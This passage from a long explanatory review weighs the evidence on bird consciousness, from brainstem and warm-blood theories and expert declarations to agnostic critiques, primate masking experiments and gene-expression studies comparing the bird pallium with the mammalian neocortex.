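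Maldarelli and Güntürkün also suggest why a bird might have layers in its sensory areas but not in the NCL. Visual input arrives as a map of the scene. If the brain has to analyse every point for edges, brightness and colour, it makes sense to stack several sheets of neurons that each preserve the map. Layers are less useful in an area that combines already processed information. On this account, layers help the brain process sensory input, but experience doesn't depend on them.

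The NCL's lack of layers is a good reply to someone who thinks only layered tissue can be conscious, but only if the NCL contributes to the crow's experience. Recurrent processing theorists would say that basic seeing happens in the sensory areas, which are layered. Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that if birds are conscious, and if their consciousness arises at least partly in the NCL, then clusters of cells can produce it. The evidence that birds are conscious therefore has to come from something other than the NCL's lack of layers, such as the recordings.

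Ruhr University Bochum's publicity for the article, *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?* (2025), is less careful than the article itself. It says that birds "subjectively experience" stimuli and show conscious processing without a cerebral cortex, and that consciousness is older than scientists had supposed. In the article, Maldarelli and Güntürkün write that the findings do not yet allow a strong conclusion, and that it is too early to say whether birds and mammals inherited consciousness or evolved it separately.

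### What the argument from the pallium assumes

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. In mammals, experience depends on certain work that the pallium does, such as combining information, keeping it active and sending it back to earlier stages.
2. Any brain tissue that does this work supports experience, however its cells are arranged.
3. The bird pallium does this work.
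4. The bird pallium therefore supports experience.

Most defenders of the neocortex disagree with Nieder mainly about premise 2, which no experiment on birds tests directly. They would accept something like premise 1, and anatomists and physiologists can check premise 3.

The case relies on what philosophers call multiple realisability, the idea that different physical structures can produce the same kind of mental state. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* uses the pallium as an example. Birds and mammals evolved a larger pallium separately, and both can now do many of the same mental tasks. Lineages with different starting points need different changes to reach the same result. This is persuasive for memory or problem-solving, because researchers can test both animals and see that the result is the same. They can't test for experience in this way, so they have to assume that it accompanies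 the abilities they can test.

A lot also depends on how finely one describes the work. If the description is just "combining information and guiding action", birds certainly do it, but so do many simpler nervous systems, and premise 2 looks doubtful. If the description includes how individual dendrites amplify signals, or the exact pattern of causes and effects that integrated information theorists consider important, premise 2 is much safer, but nobody knows whether premise 3 is true. Supporters of bird consciousness need a description in between, and they have not agreed on one.

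Using many signs of consciousness reduces reliance on any single description. In *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) propose six indicators, including goal-directed behaviour, memory for particular events, susceptibility to illusions, and brain structures able to combine the senses. They treat none as decisive and look for agreement among them, somewhat as doctors add up scores to rate how deeply unconscious a patient is. *Hallmarks of consciousness* reports that different kinds of sign, including neural and informational ones, tend to develop together across species. That makes it less likely that a bird meets one criterion by accident. It doesn't show that the signs go together because of experience, since they might all reflect a brain that processes a lot of information.

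### Experience from the brainstem

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker rejects premise 1. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he uses "consciousness" to mean whatever makes any experience possible. An animal that sees, hears or feels anything, however vaguely, is conscious in this sense, even if it never reflects on doing so. He locates the mechanism in the upper brainstem, by which he means a system that runs from the roof of the midbrain to the lower part of the region around the thalamus, and he thinks the cortex supplies richer things to be conscious of. An animal can do only one thing at a time, and must choose it based on its surroundings, its needs and the movements open to it. Merker argues that the upper brainstem combines this information to select the next act, and that this is why animals are conscious.

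Merker builds on the work of the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who removed large pieces of cortex from people with epilepsy under local anaesthetic. The patients stayed conscious and kept talking throughout. Penfield and Jasper's 1954 book drew on 750 such operations. But every patient still had plenty of cortex left, so the operations show only that consciousness can survive the loss of any of the pieces removed. Adults with massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex.

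Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly. In this condition most of the cerebral hemispheres disappear before birth, for example after a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Many of the children die young, but with good care some live for years or decades. Merker cites a 1999 report by Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who assessed four of these children and judged all four conscious by the criteria of an ordinary neurological examination. Merker also joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and in 2004 spent a week with five families, filming four hours of video.

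Merker describes children who smiled and laughed, cried and arched their backs when displeased, and responded differently to familiar people. Some preferred a particular toy or tune. A few kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked switches that turned on a toy, and seemed pleased when they did. They also had absence seizures, in which a person briefly becomes unresponsive, and their parents could tell when a child had "come back". Merker thinks these lapses of consciousness would be hard to make sense of if the children were not conscious to begin with.

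These children often have some cortex left, which could explain their behaviour. Merker answers that the surviving tissue may be damaged or cut off from the thalamus. He also notes that the children often keep some visual cortex and rarely any auditory cortex, yet they generally hear better than they see. Their hearing is consistent with their intact brainstem.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) object in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that Merker recorded impressions of five children without examining images of their cortex or testing their senses systematically. Any remaining cortex might have kept some function, especially since young brains can reorganise after an injury. They also note that removing the superior colliculus, a central part of Merker's system, has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex leaves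 people blind. This is evidence against the colliculus as the source of visual experience, though Merker's system includes other structures that might sustain experience without it.

Better scans would not fully settle the matter. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* describes a six-year-old boy who had no cerebral hemispheres but regularly turned his head and eyes towards sounds. Leftover cortex can't explain that. But turning towards a sound is much simpler behaviour than enjoying a favourite toy, and someone who thinks experience needs the hemispheres will call it an unconscious response. So doctors have not ruled out a working cortex in the children whose behaviour gives the best evidence of experience.

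Other critics accept that the brainstem matters but give it a smaller role. *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007), a reply to Merker, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but argues that experience and perception need the thalamus and cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing the children do seems to require reflective consciousness. This objection misses Merker's claim, because he leaves self-reflection out of his definition of consciousness.

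Merker has allies, including the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness*, Panksepp argued that mammals have seven basic emotions supported by circuits in the midbrain, and that they feel these emotions without help from higher areas. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* describes a patient who lost the insula on both sides of the brain. One theory makes this part of the cortex the seat of the feeling self, yet the patient could still answer questions about having a self sensibly and joked about a brain transplant. The case counts against that theory, but it does not show that feeling can do without the cortex, because the patient still had most of the rest of it. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the brainstem hypothesis a distinctly minority view but accepts that current evidence does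 not rule it out.

If Merker is right, birds are conscious, and so are almost all other vertebrates. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* draws this conclusion from the similarity of vertebrate brainstems. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein go further, and *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes their argument that insects have a structure that does much the same job as the superior colliculus. On Merker's view, a crow's large pallium affects what the crow experiences, and perhaps how much, but not whether it experiences anything. Nieder, by contrast, thinks reptiles are unlikely to be conscious. Birds are conscious on both accounts, so someone who can't decide between Nieder and Merker still has some reason to think birds are more likely to be conscious than lizards.

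### Warm blood

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey limits consciousness to birds and mammals for another reason. In *Sentience* (2022), he argues that phenomenal consciousness evolved fairly recently and that only warm-blooded animals have it. Leonardo's review of the book quotes Humphrey's suspicion that it arrived "around 200 million years ago". On this view, according to Oxford University Press's summary, octopuses and bees are intelligent but "unfeeling zombies".

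Humphrey thinks sensations depend on special feedback loops in the brain, and he links these loops to warmth partly because warmth affects speed. *How did consciousness evolve?* (Humphrey, 2023), a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, discusses how body temperature affects how fast a brain works. Warm nerves conduct signals faster than cold ones, which would help a loop keep itself going. Humphrey's argument doesn't involve cortical layers, so a bird's lack of a neocortex is no obstacle to it. Unlike Merker, Humphrey doesn't place experience in the brainstem, and he reaches the opposite conclusion about fish and reptiles.

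The Royal Institution describes Humphrey's opinion as controversial. Leonardo's reviewer objects that other animals may be sentient in a different way from humans, and that psychologists often use "sentience" for the simplest kind of awareness, which should be more widespread than consciousness. This disagreement is partly about words, because Humphrey means felt experience. A more serious problem is that birds and mammals share much besides warm blood, including a large pallium and complex behaviour, so the comparison can't show that sentience depends on warmth. A lizard basking in the sun can also be as warm as a mammal, and Humphrey would need to explain why its brain doesn't then work fast enough. Warmth could still have made large, fast brains easier to evolve without being necessary for experience.

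### What the declarations add

The 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness uses both main lines of argument. It states that lacking a neocortex does not appear to prevent an animal from having emotional states, and that the brain's basis for emotion is not confined to the cortex, which is close to Panksepp's view. It also calls birds a striking case of consciousness evolving in parallel, which is closer to Nieder's. Strictly speaking, it ascribes to all birds only the neural machinery that generates consciousness.

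The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness refers to conscious experience itself, and expresses as much confidence in it for birds as for mammals. It adds that it would be irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness when making decisions that affect an animal. This is an ethical claim, which one can accept while remaining quite unsure what any animal feels.

Neither declaration contains new data. For someone who can't assess the research, the agreement of many specialists is a reason to take bird consciousness seriously. It is a weaker reason than one might infer from the number of names, because people chose whether to sign and most of them will have relied on the same research. Expert opinion has also changed quickly. Maldarelli and Güntürkün recall that only two decades ago neuroscientists were highly sceptical about consciousness in any non-human animal,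 and a declaration written then might well have reached the opposite conclusion. The Cambridge signatories could not have considered the crow recordings, which Nieder's group published eight years later. Signatories may also agree for different reasons. A follower of Nieder and a follower of Merker could both sign the New York statement about birds while disagreeing about which part of a bird's brain is responsible for its experience.

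## The case that the evidence cannot settle the question

Some researchers object to declarations of this kind without denying that birds are conscious. These self-described agnostics think science cannot currently tell which animals have experiences, and some think it never will. In *Animal consciousness*, Hampton (2021) writes that he worries when his dog yelps, and he thinks people should give animals the benefit of the doubt when deciding how to treat them. But he wants stricter standards for a scientific claim that an animal is conscious, and he doesn't think the existing evidence meets them.

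### One behaviour, several routes

In *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (2017), the zoologist Marian Dawkins bases her case on the fact that people can often perform the same action consciously or unconsciously. We usually breathe without noticing but can take control when we want to. Someone learning an instrument concentrates on movements that later become automatic. So when a bird flees from a hawk, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it resembles a frightened person or a person who jumps back before noticing anything.

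Dawkins thinks that everyday words make this easy to miss. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux used to call the brain circuits that detect and respond to threats the "fear system". He came to regret the name because people assumed that the system's function was to produce the feeling of fear.

Her other argument, that different species can produce the same behaviour with different circuits, weakens the case for birds more than the case for monkeys. Primates process what a taste is in one part of the cortex and how pleasant it is in another, so they can quickly change how much they value a food while still recognising it. Rats have no such clear separation, and some of their taste pathways bypass the cortex. If two mammals differ this much, it is risky to infer that a crow is conscious because it behaves like a person, without knowing how the crow's brain produces the behaviour.

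Dawkins does not conclude from this that animals feel nothing. She proposes judging an animal's welfare by whether it is healthy and has what it wants, both of which researchers can measure. A caged migratory bird may be safe and well fed, yet spend hours fluttering against the bars during the migration season. Researchers can establish that it wants to leave without settling whether it feels distress.

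The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund (2018) argues in *The Mind-Evolution Problem* that lists of criteria for consciousness, such as those that Edelman, Seth and others have proposed, all depend on the human case. They share the weakness of Key's list, since a feature that accompanies consciousness in people may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Gutfreund compares relying on such features to noticing that pelicans have long wings and fly fast, and inferring that long wings make any bird fast. Anyone who reasoned this way without knowing the physics of flight would expect falcons to be slow.

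We can observe an animal's behaviour and brain activity, but not its experience. Behaviour and brain activity show that the animal detects, remembers and decides things, but people do much of this unconsciously. To find out which mental abilities go with experience, researchers ask people what they experienced. They then have to assume that the same abilities go with experience in the animal, but whether the animal has any experience is the question they are trying to answer.

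Taken strictly, the argument also undermines our knowledge of other people's experiences, which we can't observe either. We trust people's reports partly because they resemble us, and agnostics consider resemblance inadequate evidence in animals. Agnostics can reply that other people resemble us far more closely and can describe their experiences. That is a good reason to be less sure that a macaque is conscious than that a neighbour is, and less sure still about a crow, but it gives less support to a rule that no evidence from animals can count.

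### Monkeys, people and a misleading cue

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to get round the problem. The researchers looked for tasks in which people respond in opposite ways depending on whether they are aware of a stimulus, then gave those tasks to rhesus monkeys.

One task was a guessing game with two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was clearly visible, the 36 human participants easily learned to choose the opposite chest. In other trials the experimenters masked the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds. People said they had not seen it, but they chose the chest with the star more often than chance would predict. The monkeys also learned the rule when the star was visible, but when it was masked they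 chose correctly only 43.5 per cent of the time and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials.

Another task measured how fast the subjects looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, describe how a cue first appeared on the side opposite the target. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, macaques and people both found the target faster than after a cue that gave no information about the target's location. When it lasted 17 or 33 milliseconds, both were slower than after an equally brief uninformative cue. Gutfreund gives the two durations as 17 and 400 milliseconds. In all, the study compared four macaques with 145 people.

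The likely explanation is that a sudden flash draws attention by reflex. A viewer who sees the cue clearly can learn to override the reflex and look the other way. People show this ability when they report having seen the cue, so Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys also have both conscious and unconscious vision.

But a longer cue is also a stronger signal, and a monkey might learn more from a strong signal whether or not it is conscious of it. Ben-Haim's group tested this possibility in people by telling some participants about the brief cues partway through the guessing game. Many of them then began to see the cues and did nearly as well as people who had the long cues, although the signal was no stronger than before. Awareness therefore seems to matter separately from signal strength in people. The experimenters could not tell the monkeys about the brief cues, so they had to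 assume that the same holds for monkeys.

In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, Gutfreund (2024) argues that the approach is circular because human reports are the only evidence that the task separates conscious from unconscious vision. Showing that monkeys respond as people do leaves open whether they also have experiences like people's, which was the original question. Gutfreund suggests that a noticeable cue might enter a monkey's working memory and let the monkey suppress the reflex without being aware of anything. He makes a similar objection to Nieder's crow recordings.

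The charge of circularity is a little too strong. Ben-Haim's group assumed that a pattern that goes with awareness in people also goes with it in monkeys, but they did not assume that monkeys are conscious, and the monkeys could have failed to show the pattern. The experiment supports well the claim in the abstract of *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* (2021) that monkeys have two distinct modes of processing. Calling one of them conscious takes a further step, which Gutfreund rejects. Ben-Haim and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that the monkeys have conscious visual awareness "or a similarly characterized processing mode".

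Hampton objects that nobody has explained why the task should need consciousness. People can learn grammar and complicated movements unconsciously, so it would be odd if they needed consciousness just to look away from a star. He also thinks the study is less novel than it seems, because research on blindsight in monkeys had already found a similar parallel with people.

No one appears to have published a version of the experiment with birds. Birds could probably play the guessing game, since a crow could choose a chest by pecking at it. But their results would be harder to interpret than the monkeys'. Crump and Birch find the assumption about signal strength persuasive for macaques because macaque brains are so similar to ours, and a crow's brain is much less similar. The masking might not work either, since masked stimuli do not reliably produce the human pattern even in rats, which are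 much closer relatives of ours than birds are.

### Whether many tests can do better than one

Andrew Crump and Jonathan Birch agree with much of this criticism but think that better experiments could answer it. In *Animal Consciousness* (2022), they say they are already strongly inclined to regard all mammals and birds as conscious. They point out that serious critics need not deny that these animals are conscious. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, for example, assumes on non-scientific grounds that many animals have experiences, and objects only to the quality of the evidence.

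They propose looking for a threshold that recurs across many tasks. An experimenter would gradually lengthen the time a stimulus is visible and look for a sudden improvement in what the animal can do with it. If the improvement came at about 50 milliseconds in the cueing task, for example, the experimenter would then test whether it came at the same point in other tasks that seem to involve awareness in people. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another after a gap. Another is recognising by touch an object the animal has only seen, which bumblebees have done with spheres and cubes.

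If the same threshold appeared in only one or two tasks, signal strength could easily explain it. The more varied the tasks, the less plausible it is that a stronger signal happens to help with all of them at the same point. It becomes more reasonable to think that a special kind of processing begins there and supports the same abilities as conscious perception does in people. This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence even though others remain possible. Gutfreund's remark that unconscious processing is "equally consistent" with the observations doesn't refute this inference, because two hypotheses can both fit the data while one is much more plausible.

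An agnostic can still ask what makes the conscious hypothesis more plausible. A recurring threshold would be good evidence of a special kind of processing, but our reason for thinking it conscious would again be that it resembles our own. Gutfreund thinks we readily draw this conclusion because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to believe that things resembling us also feel as we do.

Research on memory has already led to the same disagreement. Fitch and colleagues describe how psychologists first separated memory for facts people can state from memory for skills they can only perform, then extended the distinction to rats and monkeys by treating trained responses as reports. In both people and animals, the first kind of memory depends on the hippocampus and nearby regions, and the second on the basal ganglia. Fitch and colleagues see this as a model for research on consciousness, because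 a distinction that began with human reports now has a basis in behaviour and the brain. Hampton accepts the parallels but says agnostics would want independent evidence that monkeys are aware of some memories and not others.

Crump and Birch's plan would also take a lot of work, because researchers would have to adapt the masking to the species' eyes and train the animals on a set of tasks. The method could miss consciousness in animals that can't learn enough tasks, though crows should be able to. Brain recordings could strengthen or undermine the behavioural results. For example, a bird might show the threshold in every task while its brain handled visible stimuli with signals travelling only forwards, whereas human brains also send signals back. Researchers would then have to decide whether they had found consciousness without feedback or two kinds of unconscious processing.

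### Measuring something without an agreed definition

In *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025) calls this difficulty the measurement problem. Researchers need data from many species to find out what consciousness is, but they need some idea of what it is before they can tell which measurements are relevant. Mikhalevich treats this as a severe case of a common problem. Physicists once faced something similar with temperature, when they had neither a settled concept nor a reliable thermometer and used each to improve the other.

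She describes several ways to start. Researchers can adopt a complete theory, but some theories exclude birds by definition, for example by tying consciousness to the mammalian cortex, while others include animals before anyone has tested them. Researchers can also collect signs of consciousness without any theory, but then they have little reason to trust the signs. Birch recommends a middle course, using modest hypotheses about how particular abilities contribute to experience and revising the list of signs as evidence comes in. Andrews would begin with the features that lead people to regard familiar animals as conscious, then use those animals to find further signs to look for in less familiar ones.

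The comparison with temperature shows that a science can begin without a definition or a perfect instrument, but it is less clear that the comparison answers Gutfreund. Different thermometers could be checked against one another in the same bath of water, whereas the only direct check on a test of consciousness is human reports, which are available for just one species. Mikhalevich also warns against mistaking the human version of a trait for the trait itself. A list of signs drawn from people could therefore fail to detect consciousness in birds.

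### What would count as progress

Dawkins wants much more detailed knowledge of the mechanisms behind behaviour before anyone argues from one species to another. In 2018 Gutfreund called strong claims about the evolution of consciousness premature until someone solves the "hard problem" of how brain activity gives rise to experience. By 2024 he considered the question of animal consciousness fundamentally unsolvable. If he is right, no experiment on birds could bring us closer to an answer, even if it revealed a lot about their cognition. His position also gives the neocortex no special importance, because we would be equally unable to know whether a macaque or a crow is conscious.

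Gutfreund argues, in part, that neural circuits fully cause behaviour, so an explanation of behaviour never needs to mention feelings. Fitch and colleagues think sceptics of this kind give up too soon. If feeling has a function of its own, an animal without feeling could not do everything a feeling animal does, and the difference should show in behaviour. They admit they are betting on future science.

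Hampton would welcome such a discovery. Hampton and Jackson argue in *Endorsing Nonhuman Consciousness Is Defensible Ethics but Dubious Science* that to make progress, researchers must specify something that consciousness causes and that cannot happen without it. They could then infer consciousness in any animal that did that thing. Crump and Birch are looking for much the same kind of ability, but they are willing to start from the ones that seem to need awareness in people, while Hampton first wants to know why those abilities need it. If crows showed the same threshold in a dozen different tasks, Crump and Birch would count that as strong evidence of conscious perception, but Hampton would still need an explanation of why those tasks require consciousness.

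## Whether the bird pallium and the neocortex share an origin

Crump and Birch trust comparisons between macaques and people partly because their brains are so similar. How much we should trust comparisons with crows depends partly on whether the main parts of a crow's forebrain evolved from the same ancestral structures as the main parts of ours. For much of the twentieth century, anatomists thought they did not.

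### Edinger's scheme and the new names

Around 1900 the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger proposed that brains evolved by adding new parts. He thought the forebrain of early vertebrates was mostly striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia, and that mammals later added the neocortex. Most of a bird's forebrain looks like a mammal's striatum, a mass of cells without layers, so Edinger took it for an overgrown striatum. Anatomists therefore named its regions the paleostriatum, archistriatum, neostriatum and hyperstriatum. They associated the striatum with instinct and habit, which gave them a reason to think that birds were capable of little else.

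From the 1960s, chemical stains undermined this scheme. A mammal's striatum is rich in dopamine and in acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down one of the brain's signalling chemicals. In birds, stains for these substances coloured only a modest region at the base of the hemisphere and left the large mass above it pale. *Adult Striatal Neurogenesis* (2025) lists other features this region shares with the rodent striatum, including two more signalling molecules, dense dopamine receptors and similar connections. Meanwhile, the American neuroanatomist Harvey Karten and others traced nerve fibres through the rest of the pigeon's forebrain and found that the dorsal ventricular ridge receives visual and auditory signals from the thalamus, as the neocortex does.

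In 2002 a group of specialists agreed to rename the neostriatum the nidopallium, the archistriatum the arcopallium, and the lower part of the hyperstriatum the mesopallium. Anton Reiner and colleagues published the new names in 2004, and Erich Jarvis and colleagues made the case for them to a wider readership in 2005. *Birds may represent a useful animal model for studying human mental disorders* (2025) dates the end of the striatal view to the 2002 decision, but the old names have lingered. A 2015 paper on consciousness, *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates*, still lists a neostriatum and an archistriatum and calls them homologous to the neocortex.

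That claim goes further than the renaming. The specialists agreed that most of a bird's forebrain is pallium. A mammal's pallium includes the neocortex, but also the hippocampus, the smell-processing piriform cortex and part of the amygdala, a group of cell clusters involved in emotion. The new names did not specify which of these structures the ridge corresponds to.

### Two ways to match the parts

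Karten matched the parts by their connections. In the neocortex, a signal passes from input neurons in layer 4 to integrating neurons in layers 2 and 3, and then to output neurons in layers 5 and 6. Karten compared this chain with the one in the ridge and proposed that birds and mammals inherited the same cell types, which birds arrange in clusters and mammals in layers. *A hypothesis for the evolution of the upper layers of the neocortex* (2015) describes how he also matched whole areas. In his proposal, the hyperpallium, on the direct route through the thalamus, corresponds to the visual and touch areas of the neocortex, and the ridge, on the midbrain route, corresponds to areas in the temporal lobe.

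The Spanish neuroanatomist Luis Puelles and others compare how the pallium develops in bird and mammal embryos. Each of the four zones of the embryonic pallium switches on its own combination of genes and produces its own excitatory neurons, the cells that carry signals from one region to another. Only the hyperpallium comes from the same zone as the neocortex. The nidopallium and arcopallium grow from the ventral zone, which in mammals forms the piriform cortex and part of the amygdala. In later versions of this account, the mesopallium grows from the lateral zone, so its counterparts in mammals would be the insula and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the insula.

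| Region in birds | Counterpart according to Karten's account | Counterpart according to the embryonic account |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpallium | Visual and touch areas of the neocortex | Neocortex |
| Entopallium | Layer 4 of the neocortex | Piriform cortex or part of the amygdala |
| Nidopallium around it | Layers 2 and 3 | Piriform cortex or part of the amygdala |
| Mesopallium | Integrating neurons, like those of layers 2 and 3 | Claustrum and insula |
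| Arcopallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Part of the amygdala |

If Karten is right, a neuron in the entopallium should resemble a layer 4 neuron in the genes it expresses as well as in its connections. If Puelles is right, its closest mammalian relatives should be in the piriform cortex or the amygdala, and any resemblance to layer 4 should come from having a similar function.

In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) describe another model, with six embryonic zones instead of four. Jarvis and colleagues proposed a third model in 2013, which treats the bird pallium as a continuum in which the regions above and below the brain's fluid-filled cavity mirror each other. In that model the hyperpallium and nidopallium are closely related, whereas Puelles derives them from different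 zones.

### What marker genes could show

In 2012 Dugas-Ford, Rowell and Ragsdale tested Karten's account with genes that are active in particular layers of the neocortex. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* (2013) reviews their results. Two genes that mark layer 4 in mammals were active in the parts of the bird pallium that receive signals from the thalamus: the entopallium, the auditory area called Field L and part of the hyperpallium. A gene that marks the output neurons in layer 5 was active in the arcopallium and the hyperpallium. Dugas-Ford and colleagues concluded that Karten was right about the cell types.

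According to the review, the results also fit the embryonic account. The hyperpallium contained both the input and the output markers, so it alone could be the counterpart of the whole neocortical circuit. The same markers in the ridge would then need another explanation, such as similar functions requiring similar genes.

Later studies with more markers gave less consistent results. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (2014) reports that three markers of layers 2 and 3 were active together in one part of the chick and turtle pallium, which fits Karten's account. But *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* (2019) reports that six genes that mark the deep layers in mice did not show a matching pattern in chicks. A few genes are weak evidence of ancestry because an animal can use the same gene in unrelated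 cells.

### When and where neurons are born

In February 2025 *Science* published three papers that compared birds and mammals in much more detail. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, examined whether birds, reptiles and mammals (together called amniotes) build their sensory circuits in the same order. The researchers injected embryos with a molecule that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons born soon after the injection keep this label, so the researchers could see where neurons of a known age had settled once the brain had developed.

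In a mouse's neocortex, the output neurons of the deep layers are born first, followed by the input neurons of layer 4 and then the integrating neurons of layers 2 and 3. In the chick's ridge, by contrast, the input neurons of the entopallium appeared first, and the last neurons at that level of the brain stayed at the inner edge of the nidopallium and did not join the visual circuit. The order also varied within the ridge, since most neurons in Field L were born late.

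The hyperpallium follows neither pattern. Most of its neurons appeared in the middle and late periods, and neurons from both periods spread through its input, integrating and output regions, so a neuron's birth date did not predict its function. The hyperpallium and the neocortex grow from the same embryonic zone but develop by different rules, which complicates any simple match between them based on embryonic origin.

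In geckos, the input neurons came first in the ridge, as in chicks, but the output neurons came first in the dorsal cortex, as in mice. The dorsal cortex is a small layered area that grows from the same zone as the neocortex. The common ancestor may therefore have had the mouse's sequence in its dorsal zone, with birds losing it later. But the researchers had only eight gecko embryos for this experiment and ran no statistical tests on them.

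Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared the genes that early-born neurons used 11 days after labelling, in 3,123 chick neurons and a matching sample from mice. A computer program grouped the pooled cells by similarity. All four groups of inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, contained a mix of chick and mouse cells, but four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species. Only one group of early-born excitatory neurons in the chick clearly resembled any in the mouse. Those cells lay mainly in the mesopallium, and the matching mouse cells mainly in the deep layers of the cortex and around the claustrum.

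The researchers infer from this that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals probably evolved separately. They assume that animals that inherited a circuit from a common ancestor should also have inherited the way it develops. They support this with their earlier finding that neurons in the cerebellum appear in much the same sequence across amniotes. Critics can reply that development sometimes changes while the finished structure stays the same. The embryologist Gavin de Beer noted that the gut, which all vertebrates inherited, forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks and from its floor in lampreys.

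Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that their method cannot rule out homology, because the common ancestor might have had the circuit and its descendants might have changed how they build it. They consider separate origins the simpler explanation, partly because nobody has described such three-stage circuits in amphibians and later work failed to confirm an early proposal that fish have them. Their judgement is reasonable, but the University of the Basque Country's announcement, *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025), goes further and presents separate evolution as established.

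They also simulated how different building sequences could lead to similar circuits. They added neurons to randomly wired networks at the rates they had measured in mice and chicks, and both networks developed similar spontaneous activity. This makes convergence more plausible but can't show that it happened, because an inherited circuit with altered development might behave the same way.

### Comparing the pallium cell by cell

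A cell uses only some of its genes at any time, and the active ones produce RNA. By measuring the RNA in individual cell nuclei, researchers can sort neurons into types without deciding in advance which genes matter. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), the preprint of the second *Science* paper, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues did this for 91,829 cells from adult chickens. They located the types in slices of brain and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. They also sampled 142,429 cells from chick embryos at eight stages, from the sixth day in the egg to the nineteenth, just before hatching.

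Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had clear counterparts in mice, though not always in the same place. For example, one type found in a small part of the mouse amygdala is spread across the whole chicken pallium. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus also matched well, but those elsewhere had diverged. The most informative example is the type concentrated in the ridge's input areas. These neurons express one of the genes that Dugas-Ford and colleagues used as a marker of layer 4. But when Zaremba and colleagues compared their overall gene activity with that of mouse neurons, the best match was in the piriform cortex, as the embryonic account predicts.

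The mesopallium only partly fits that account. One of its cell types closely matched the main type in the mouse claustrum and a group of lizard cells that other researchers had already identified with the claustrum. Other mesopallial neurons unexpectedly resembled those in the deepest layers of the neocortex. Some of these deep neocortical neurons send signals to the thalamus, whereas mesopallial neurons mostly send theirs to other parts of the hemisphere. Zaremba and colleagues think the resemblance is unlikely to result from convergent evolution, because the two sets of cells have different functions. They suggest that the mesopallium may be homologous to early-born neurons in several zones of the mammalian pallium.

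The chicken atlas also gives reason for caution in inferring ancestry from resemblance. In adult chickens, several types of neuron in the hyperpallium were almost indistinguishable from types in the nidopallium. Two of these shared types had a few genes whose expression differed between the regions, and most of the others had none. Jarvis and colleagues had attributed this likeness to a common embryonic source. But in the embryos, the two regions had separate lineages that grew more alike during development. Earlier tracing experiments had found no excitatory neurons moving between the regions. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the regions finish converging soon after hatching, when the chick starts to receive far more sensory input and both regions perform similar functions.

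If neurons from different embryonic zones can become this similar within one bird, similar gene activity in an adult bird and an adult mouse doesn't show that they inherited the cells from a common ancestor. Zaremba and colleagues found more informative evidence in embryos, where early neurons of the nidopallium resembled those of the developing mouse amygdala, piriform cortex and neighbouring entorhinal cortex. This resemblance was much weaker in adults.

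### Comparing the switches that control genes

The third *Science* paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), compares enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on in particular cells. Proteins bind to short sequences within an enhancer, and each type of cell has characteristic combinations of these sequences. These combinations can survive even when evolution has changed the rest of the enhancer beyond recognition.

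The researchers sampled 23,179 cells from the forebrains of chickens 15 days after hatching and identified the stretches of DNA that were open to binding in each cell type. They trained computer models to predict the cell type from the DNA sequence alone, with separate models for chickens, mice and humans. When they gave a chicken sequence to a model trained on mouse or human data, the model's prediction indicated which mammalian cell type used the most similar code.

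The models matched inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells in birds and mammals almost one to one. They matched excitatory neurons less closely, often linking one type in the chicken to several in mammals. The strongest match was between neurons in the mesopallium and neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex. A type found in both the hyperpallium and nidopallium was most like neurons in layers 2 and 3 and in the piriform cortex. Neurons in the entopallium were only moderately similar to those in layer 4.

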